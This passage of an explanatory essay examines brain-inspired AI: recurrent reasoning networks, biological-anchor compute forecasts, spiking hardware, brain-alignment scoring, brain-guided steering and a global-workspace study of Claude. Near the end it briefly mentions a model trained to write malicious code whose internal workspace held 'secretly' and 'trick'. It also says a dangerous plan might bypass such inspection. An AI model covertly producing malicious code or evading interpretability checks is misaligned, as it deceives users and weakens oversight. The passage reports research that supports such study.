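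The success of recurrence in HRM is weak evidence for copying brains because recurrence, though brains have it, is such a general feature. Any computer program with a loop applies the same instructions repeatedly to its own results. As ARC Prize notes, an earlier network called the Universal Transformer already had both a loop around a transformer and a learned stopping rule. HRM's loop also depends on receiving the correct answer after every pass in training, and people seldom learn that way. HRM and the brain may both refine their answers, but there is little evidence that they use the same algorithm, in Marr's sense.

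A feature unrelated to neuroscience has also improved these networks. A solved Sudoku stays solved if you swap all its 3s and 7s. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) built this symmetry into a network of 2 million weights, so the network didn't have to learn it from thousands of altered copies of puzzles. They report that it beat earlier recurrent networks on ordinary Sudokus and could also handle grids of other sizes, up to 25 by 25, after training only on 9 by 9 grids.

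### How the scores compare with those of general models

Wang and colleagues compared HRM's 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. But o3-mini-high's score was on the hidden set, where HRM later scored 32%. The set has so few puzzles that 32% and 34.5% are effectively a tie, which is still remarkable for a network of HRM's size.

General models have since moved well ahead. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) gives 75.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, again on the hidden sets, compared with HRM's 32% and 2%. Newer general models have scored even higher. The small recurrent networks have improved too. Shakhvalieva and colleagues report 59.5% and 11.7% for theirs, which has 13.6 million weights. Several of their scores for retrained versions of older networks are identical to those in the original papers, so their comparisons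 with those networks need some caution. Gemini 3 Pro can also attempt a puzzle it has just received and do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter, while HRM needs training on each puzzle it attempts.

The small networks look better on Sudoku-Extreme, where language models scored 0% in tests by Wang and colleagues and others. But an ordinary program that tries numbers and backtracks can solve any solvable Sudoku. The result is evidence that recurrence helps a network learn this kind of search from examples, not that the network reasons better overall.

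### A test for brain-inspired claims

The history of HRM suggests a test for anyone who claims that a feature borrowed from the brain improves a machine:

1. Build a second version without the feature and leave everything else the same.
2. Train both versions on the same data, and spend the same effort on tuning them.
3. Match their size and their computation. If one change makes it impossible to match both, as recurrence does, run one comparison at equal size and another at equal computation.
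4. Measure both versions on problems that their designers haven't seen, and repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance.

The remaining difference is the feature's contribution. Recurrence does well on the third step, which is the hardest to satisfy. The slow and fast modules have at most a small advantage on ARC-AGI-1, even with extra computation, and no consistent advantage at equal size. Readers would have known most of this in June 2025 if Wang and colleagues had included an ordinary transformer with the outer loop in their paper.

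Removing one feature at a time can miss features that help only in combination. In the ARC Prize figures, the two modules made no difference in a single pass but a small difference over many passes. A test without the loop would not have shown this. Testing combinations as well would catch such effects, but ten features already give 1,024 combinations.

All these experiments also used small networks and puzzles that don't change while the network works on them. Separate slow and fast modules might be more useful to a robot that has to adjust its balance from moment to moment while following an hour-long plan. An engineer could test this by building the robot's controller with and without the separate modules and comparing the two.

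## The brain as a yardstick for computation, energy and data

HRM's designers copied features of the brain, but others use the brain only to estimate how much computation, energy and data a reasoning machine will need. Researchers can easily measure the brain's power consumption and roughly count the words a child hears, but the brain's computing speed is much harder to estimate.

### How many operations a brain performs

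In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed sooner, but human-level AI did not follow.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computation it takes to match the human brain. The computation is counted in operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

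The first method, which Carlsmith trusts most, counts signals between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a spike reaches each one about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He expects learning and other processes in the brain to fit within the same range, though he calls the science "very far from settled".

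The second method starts with a program that does part of the brain's job. One image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ a second at ten pictures a second. If it would need 100 times as much computation to match human performance, and if this task takes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, then the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Carlsmith admits that some of these inputs are "very made-up".

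The third method uses physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases 8 bits, an ideal computer with that power could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. This isn't a strict limit on what it takes to match the brain, because the brain may not compute by erasing bits as a digital computer does.

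The fourth method compares how quickly brains and supercomputers move information. One comparison gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, but Carlsmith did not check it in detail.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and a more efficient design than the brain's might need less.

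### From one lifetime to all of evolution

A computer fast enough to run a reasoning program may be far too slow to train one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the computation needed for training. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the economy enormously. Her simplest comparison is with the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds:

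10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

She considered six comparisons of this kind, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being the best guide.

| Anchor | What training would require | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation in 32 years, multiplied by about 1,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network of roughly the brain's computing power, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
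| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | About as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (750 million), with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

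Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes the horizon as how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A longer horizon greatly increases the computation needed for training. Suppose a network performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ trials to learn. If each trial lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ operations. If each lasts a year, it takes about 3 × 10³⁶.

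For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had about as much computing power as a nematode worm, or 10,000 operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

She multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 because AI systems learn from far more data than people do, and because evolution may give babies a head start in recognising faces, objects and language. She also cited a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that making an artificial device typically costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as growing its natural counterpart. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

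### Machines that have passed a lifetime's computation

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. These figures are about 20 and 500 times the estimated 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime. But Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain puts a lifetime anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶, so GPT-4's training could have used anywhere from a fifth of a lifetime's computation to 2,000 lifetimes' worth.

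On the middle estimate, a lifetime's computation was not enough to produce a machine with all the abilities of an educated adult, at least with the methods used for GPT-4. This doesn't refute Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she raised a thousandfold to 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as Grok 4's training used. But she was assuming the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020's algorithms, well above the adjusted anchor. So the lifetime anchor now looks too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a probability of only 5%.

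In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that all these comparisons are worthless for predicting when AI will arrive, because "the resource gets consumed differently". The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concluded that human-level AI would appear as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. We can see that this inference would be silly because we know how differently neurons and transistors use energy. He argues that comparisons of computation would look just as silly if we understood how brains and future machines use it.

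He also gives a reason to expect a well-designed machine to need less computation than a brain. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to recognise a face in roughly 100 steps, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel tasks one after another, but using a thousand slow processors doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

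Cotra's defenders reply that the anchors are useful as rough upper limits. If people know an expensive method for building a machine, by the time they can afford it, someone will have used it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answers that this argument holds only if the expensive method would succeed. Defenders add that computation is a better guide than electricity because AI systems have improved steadily as their training computation has grown.

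The record since 2020 partly supports each side. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that progress came mainly from more computation and better use of it, without the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected. But he was right that Cotra's dates were too late. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, an estimate based mostly on a single paper about image recognition. It grew by about 200% a year. Effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, rose 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When an analyst put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, its estimate moved to 2030.

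The brain matters less to such a forecast than the name "biological anchors" suggests. It provides a rough target, but how soon machines reach that target depends mostly on engineers and investors. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the predicted date by only about a year. Closing a millionfold gap takes about six years at that rate and about eleven at the slower rate Cotra expected.

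### Energy

The comparison comes out very differently in electricity. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in a billion seconds. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an earlier model, with about 3 × 10²³ operations, only a third of the lifetime estimate. Yet David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that this took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 230 times what the brain uses. By these estimates, training GPT-3 took fewer operations than a human upbringing but far more energy, so a forecaster's conclusion would have depended on which yardstick they used.

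Running a trained model takes amounts of computation and power closer to the brain's than training it does. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. But a model needs to be trained only once, however many copies are made, whereas each person has to grow up separately.

A machine may use less energy than a person for some tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in about a minute, and many of the answers would take a person longer than that to write. The figure comes from the company and excludes training, and difficult questions take more energy than average ones. Whether the brain is more efficient therefore depends on the task and on whether training is included.

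### Data

People have a clearer advantage in learning from little data. A child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which at three-quarters of a word per token is over 2,000 times what the child has heard. In 2025, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, roughly 270,000 times the child's total.

Children also see and touch the things people talk about. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around 50 times the data in a large language model's training text. But vision can't be the whole explanation, because children who are blind from birth also learn to talk.

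Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM competition have trained language models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers reported that, on the competition's tests, the best entries in the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding. Learning grammar evidently does not require trillions of words, but these small models lack a large model's knowledge of the world, and a 13-year-old can do much more than pass such tests.

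The winning methods had little to do with how children learn. Many teams in 2023 tried presenting simple sentences before complicated ones, and most gained little or nothing. The 2024 winner combined two ordinary training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The organisers also found that entries trained with more computation tended to do better, often because they went over the same text many times. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes. Extra computation can therefore make up for some of the missing data, so training a machine on as little data as a child receives may widen the gap between its energy use and the brain's.

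### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

Some engineers try to copy the brain's economy with energy by making artificial neurons communicate in spikes. A typical spiking unit keeps a running total, v, that leaks away over time:

v ← βv + Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is that input's weight, and β is the fraction of the total v that carries over to the next step. If v reaches a threshold, the unit spikes and resets v to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1, β is 0.9, and a single input has a weight of 0.6. One spike raises v to 0.6. A second spike on the next step raises it to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, so the unit spikes. If the second spike comes ten steps after the first, v reaches only about 0.81 and the unit doesn't spike.

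This can save energy because the unit does no addition when its inputs are silent. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the nervous system, take advantage of this. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester, home of the million-processor SpiNNaker machine, explains in an interview in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that such systems put processors to sleep until a spike arrives. They also keep information close to where they use it, as the brain does, which saves the energy an ordinary computer spends moving data between its memory and its processor. But only some algorithms suit this hardware.

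The energy savings depend on how often the units fire. An ordinary layer connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units performs a million multiplications. If 5% of the inputs spike in one time step, a spiking layer performs 50,000 additions. But a single spike carries little information, and if the network needs 20 time steps to give an accurate answer, the layer performs a million additions. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication, but the chip also uses energy to deliver the spikes and update every running total. Zhanglu Yan, Zhenyu Bai and Weng-Fai Wong calculated in 2024 that one image network using six time steps would save energy on most hardware only if more than 93% of its neurons were silent.

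Recent results with language models are promising but hard to interpret. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. They reported up to three times the speed of transformer-based models on a small conventional processor, using half the energy. But they changed both the model and the chip, so it is unclear from the comparison how much the brain-inspired hardware contributed.

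In the same year, Chinese researchers released SpikingBrain, whose 7-billion-weight version began responding to a 4-million-token text over 100 times faster than an ordinary transformer. That speed came mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from spikes. The spiking scheme left about 69% of the network's signals at zero, but the researchers used conventional processors, which can't take full advantage of those zeros to save energy. A fair test of spiking would run the same model on the same chip with and without spikes, then compare the spiking version with the best ordinary model on the best ordinary chip.

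Spiking networks are also hard to train. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in a weight would alter the output, but such a change usually leaves a unit's spikes unchanged. The calculated effect is then zero, and the network learns nothing. Engineers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during the backward calculation. This works, but the estimates are approximate, and the computer has to trace them back through every time step. *Bridging Brains and Machines* still lists combining spikes with large language models among the field's main unsolved problems.

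### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

The same survey lists catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, as an unsolved problem. For example, a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can solve task A, which requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. Task B requires an output of 4 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on task B raises w₁ to 4 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is 0. The network now outputs 5 instead of 2 on task A, although weights of 4 and −2 would have solved both tasks.

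In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences and later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new. A network can do the same by storing some old examples and training on them alongside the new ones. In the example above, replaying task A would push w₂ down to −2. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced another method, which imitates the way the brain seems to protect important synapses. It penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.

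Replay works well, but storing old examples takes space and can be a problem when they are private. Replay methods also need to be compared with a strong baseline. In 2020 Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania tested a deliberately simple method that keeps a balanced sample of past examples and trains a new network on them from scratch whenever it has to make predictions. It matched or beat many sophisticated methods, even on tests designed for those methods.

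Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and let it change only the few slots most relevant to each new fact. After ordinary training on the new facts, the model's score on questions it could previously answer fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by only 11% with their method, which learned the new facts equally well. The hippocampus is also thought to keep memories separate by using few cells for each, but the researchers chose their slots with a statistical technique from document search.

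Google researchers drew more directly on the brain for Hope (2025), a network whose parts update at several speeds, by analogy with brain rhythms. They reported that it did better on language tests than a transformer of similar size, but only slightly better than Titans, an earlier Google design. The comparison with Titans is a better guide to what the additional speeds contributed, because Titans already had a memory that keeps learning while in use.

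Many AI assistants avoid forgetting in a simpler way, by leaving the language model's weights unchanged and saving notes in a separate store. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a store with seven layers, including working, episodic and semantic memory, and algorithms named after processes such as forgetting and sleep. On questions about long conversations, a flat version of the store did about as well as the full system when both used the same text-embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar passages. Both scored very low on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and irrelevant information, with 0.059 for the flat version and 0.058 for the full system.

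On a second test, ZenBrain answered 47.7% of questions correctly, while two rival memory systems, Letta and Mem0, scored 48.4% and 47.2%. A model that read the whole history scored 52.2%, but it read about 110 times as much text when answering. The test did not measure the effect of the seven layers, because the version Bering tested did not include them. His published code library also has no replay, the process that the theory of the hippocampus and cortex relies on most.

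Bering argues that a component's contribution may show only under a heavy load. In his simulation, 14 of the 15 components could each be removed without apparent harm under a moderate load. Under a heavier load, with more facts and faster forgetting, nine of the removals consistently reduced quality, in one case by 94%. The argument is reasonable, but the simulation used simplified stand-ins for the components, so it can't show that the real ones help. Testing that would require running the full system and the flat store under the same heavy load, with real conversations and the same text-embedding model.

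## What likeness between brains and models shows

A network can come to resemble a brain without anyone having designed it to. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, yet their internal activity partly matches brain recordings from people reading the same text, and they make some of the same mistakes as people. We need to know what the comparison measures before we can conclude that such a model reasons as a brain does, or that it therefore deserves some of the trust we would give a sensible person.

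### Scoring a model against a brain

Most comparisons use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. People read or hear sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences. Researchers then calculate the model's brain predictivity in three steps:

1. They fit a linear map from the model's activity to each voxel's response, using perhaps 80% of the sentences. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activities of the model's units, the predicted response is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise Σ(response − prediction)² + λΣwᵢ². The second term penalises large weights, because a model with thousands of units could otherwise fit the noise in the recordings.
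2. They use the map to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
3. They divide this correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best result that such noisy recordings allow. One way to estimate it is to see how well other people's brains predict this person's.

If a model's predictions correlate at 0.15 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.30, the model scores 50%. The details vary between studies. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, for example, so *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) allowed for delays of 2 to 9 seconds.

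Two machines can predict brain activity equally well while computing in different ways. Suppose people add small numbers in a scanner, and one voxel's response is always 1 more than twice the answer. One machine counts up from the first number, and another looks up the answer in a memorised table. Each has a unit whose activity equals the answer, so doubling either unit's activity and adding 1 predicts the voxel's response exactly.

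| Problem | Unit in the counting machine | Unit in the look-up machine | Voxel's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 + 4 (held out) | 7 | 7 | 15 |

For both machines, the first three problems give the map "response = 2 × unit + 1", which correctly predicts 15 for the fourth. Both score perfectly, but the table machine can't add 37 and 48 if its table stops at 9 + 9. Recording the intermediate steps might distinguish them, since only the counting machine passes through 4, 5 and 6 to get from 3 to 7, but fMRI is usually too slow to capture such steps.

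### When a high score misleads

Held-out data are a good test only if they differ enough from the data used for fitting. Neighbouring sentences in a passage share a topic, and brain recordings made close together in time tend to be similar. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined a popular dataset that earlier researchers had shuffled, so that sentences from one passage ended up in both the fitting set and the test set. With shuffled data, even features that had nothing to do with language scored extremely well. The middle layers of GPT2-XL matched the brain best when the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, but the early and late layers did best on shuffled data.

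In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions don't reveal why a model predicts well. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape usually goes with a certain texture and background. A network that relies on texture may therefore predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape.

Experimenters can separate shape from texture by changing one and not the other. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network chose it 22% of the time. Bowers and colleagues reviewed many controlled experiments of this kind and concluded that the networks with the best brain scores explained almost none of the results.

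James DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom run Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, replied that the critics had not offered a better model that could take in any image and predict a response. They wanted to add the psychologists' experiments to the ranking. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. Later networks have done better on some of these tests. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time.

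These are good reasons to keep building network models of vision. But they don't justify inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, and the claim that a model works like a brain depends on that inference.

The same problem arises with language. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) compared small transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. When both had trained on the same text, the LSTMs predicted brain activity better than the GPT-2 transformers in most of the brain's language network. Training improved these predictions for every kind of model, so they do reflect something that models learn. But how well a model predicted the next word was a poor guide to how well it predicted brain activity.

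### Whether likeness rises with capability

If a model's ability to predict brain activity measured how well it reasons, that ability should keep rising as models reason better. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* cites some support for this, including evidence that likeness to the brain increases modestly with model size. It also cites evidence that widening a network without improving its performance can make it worse at predicting brain activity.

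Newer results suggest that the increase stops early. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues compared seven models that process video, audio and text together. The models' correlations with brain activity ranged only from 0.337 to 0.381 and had no significant relation to their scores on three capability tests. However, seven models are too few to rule out a relation.

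Brain scores may mostly reflect a model's command of language. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites a study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues that followed language models through training. As the models learned, their likeness to the brain's language network was more closely related to their grasp of formal linguistic rules than to their world knowledge or reasoning.

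People don't seem to do much of their logical reasoning in the brain's language network. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, argue that the "language of thought" is not a natural language. Their evidence came from scans of 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, and from people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage. So even a perfect match between a model and the language network would be weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

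### Taking the brain-like features out

Intervening on a model can show whether the features that make it resemble a brain also help it perform. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models that researchers deliberately tuned to predict brain activity badly. In one comparison, which used the older language model BERT and brain recordings from people reading *Harry Potter*, the match with the brain fell significantly for six participants, but the model's skill at language modelling did not change significantly. Other abilities may be more sensitive, since Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that making a model less like the brain can lower its average score across more than 200 linguistic tasks.

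Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a network's activity as a few active features chosen from a very large set. They picked the features that best predicted the brain activity of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*, and set them to zero in three models. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of other features that were about as active.

In one of the models, Qwen3-Omni, zeroing 98 brain-aligned features reduced accuracy on the OmniBench test from 61.3% to 51.7%, while zeroing the control features reduced it by only about half a point. But across five tests, zeroing the brain-aligned features reduced Qwen3-Omni's accuracy by only 1.7 points more than zeroing the control features did, and in the other two models the difference was close to zero. The large drop on OmniBench may also have occurred because a person watching a sitcom and a model answering questions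 about video and sound both have to recognise faces, voices and words. Features that help with this could predict brain activity even if the model and the brain use them in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the brain's organisation to improve the models. They gave each model seven small add-on modules, called experts, one for each network in a standard division of the cortex. They trained each expert on questions about scenes that had most engaged its network, then adapted all seven to other tests. These models beat models with randomly initialised experts in 14 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

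As with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the comparison changed two things at once. The random experts had not received the first round of training, so the improvement might have come from extra training on audiovisual questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the right control, which is to train experts on the same questions grouped in a way unrelated to the brain.

### Steering a model with brain scans

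In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) of Peking University and Tsinghua University went further and used brain scans to change a model's answers. The scans came from ten adults who had each judged 70 logical conclusions true or false. Some problems were about categories (if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, is Ken pink?), and others were about order (if Ned is slower than Max and Max is slower than Sam, is Sam slower than Ned?).

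They first measured how well ten language models predicted activity in brain regions involved in deduction. When both types of problem were analyzed together, the models reached about 76% of the noise ceiling. That ceiling was a correlation of only 0.257, so the models' correlation was about 0.2. Within either type alone, the models reached only 27% of the ceiling, or a correlation of about 0.08.

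The drop from 76% to 27% suggests that much of the match came from telling the two types apart. Suppose a voxel responds at about 10 to every category problem and about 20 to every ordering problem. A machine that recognises only the type of problem could predict this voxel's response very well across the whole set, but it couldn't predict the small variations within a type or solve any of the problems. The 27% was still significantly more than untrained models achieved.

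To steer a model, Xiao and colleagues fitted a linear map W from its activity r to a person's scan v. They then calculated which small change in r would make the predicted scan, Wr, more similar to v. If S is the similarity, the direction of that change is:

Wᵀ × (gradient of S with respect to Wr)

They took problems that the model had got wrong and a person had got right, and pushed the model's activity in this direction step by step. In six models, they could correct every wrong answer this way.

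That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had only two possible answers, so correcting a wrong one meant flipping it. A program checked the answer every five steps and stopped as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. The researchers also counted a problem as corrected if the scans of any one of the ten people worked. But random numbers did significantly worse than the scans under the same procedure, so the scans contributed something. Averaging the successful directions also improved performance on new problems in four of the six models.

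Adding the scans to ordinary training on the right answers raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across ten models, with gains from 0.5 to 6.4. The "up to 13%" in the paper's abstract comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on another type of logic problem. It is the difference between the best of five runs trained with the scans (83.7%) and the best of five trained without them (70.5%).

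It isn't clear what the models learned from the scans. A person who judges a conclusion correctly also presses the correct button, and the regions analyzed included the precentral gyrus, which controls movement. The scans might therefore have contained traces of the right answer. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues report that scans worked better than training targets built from the correct labels. The scans could also be compared with steering methods that need no brain data, such as the reasoning directions that *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts from a model's own activity.

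Such controls matter because a language model can appear to use brain data while ignoring it. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), researchers gave a small Llama model brain scans and trained it to reconstruct the language people had heard. The model largely ignored the noisy scans and predicted the next words from the previous ones. The paper recommends always testing such systems without the real brain data.

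### Something like a global workspace

The most detailed recent evidence of brain-like organisation in a language model doesn't use brain recordings. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can read it. We can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

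Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with information that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity, h, would affect the activity of the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

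The researchers averaged over a thousand texts, and over the current and later positions in each, to find which words the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction in the layer's activity for each word or part of a word. They call the combinations of a small number of these directions the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

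The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the direction for "spider" became active although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers split a broader representation of the unspoken middle step into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, though that part usually made up only 10 to 15% of the representation. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28% of trials, and in just 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

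Routine processing didn't need the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten most active directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected judgements of sentiment or multiple-choice questions about facts. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in the J-space.

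Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in a commentary invited by Anthropic, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but they list several differences from the brain. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace cells with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model does. The brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, but a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. They also wanted better evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues later tested a blend of two country names and found that the model settled on one country from about a third of the way through its layers.

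Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experiences, and they don't claim that the models reproduce the brain's whole architecture. They also don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan. Their method can miss ideas that have no single-token name, and a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space.

This is much stronger evidence than a brain score, because the researchers changed the model's internal states and predicted the effects. It shows that the model uses intermediate steps, but not that those steps are sound. If "ant" replaces "spider" in its internal states, the model reasons correctly from the wrong animal and reaches the wrong answer. A workspace may help people notice deception, but having one doesn't make a model trustworthy. A model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code also had one, and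 its J-space contained the words "secretly" and "trick".

### A model trained on human choices

Centaur is an attempt to train a model directly to behave like people. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then added a small set of weights to Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained the added weights to predict each person's choices.

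The researchers tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. They scored it by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur also made good predictions when the researchers changed a task's story, for example from spaceships to flying carpets, or its structure. Its internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data.

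Wei Liu and Nai Ding questioned whether Centaur understood the tasks. They removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Someone who followed the new order would have pressed J, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. Even when given only a record of earlier choices, it predicted better than the psychologists' models in some tasks. It did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But people's choices form patterns, such as repeating an option that has just paid off, and a model can predict many of them without being given a description of the task.

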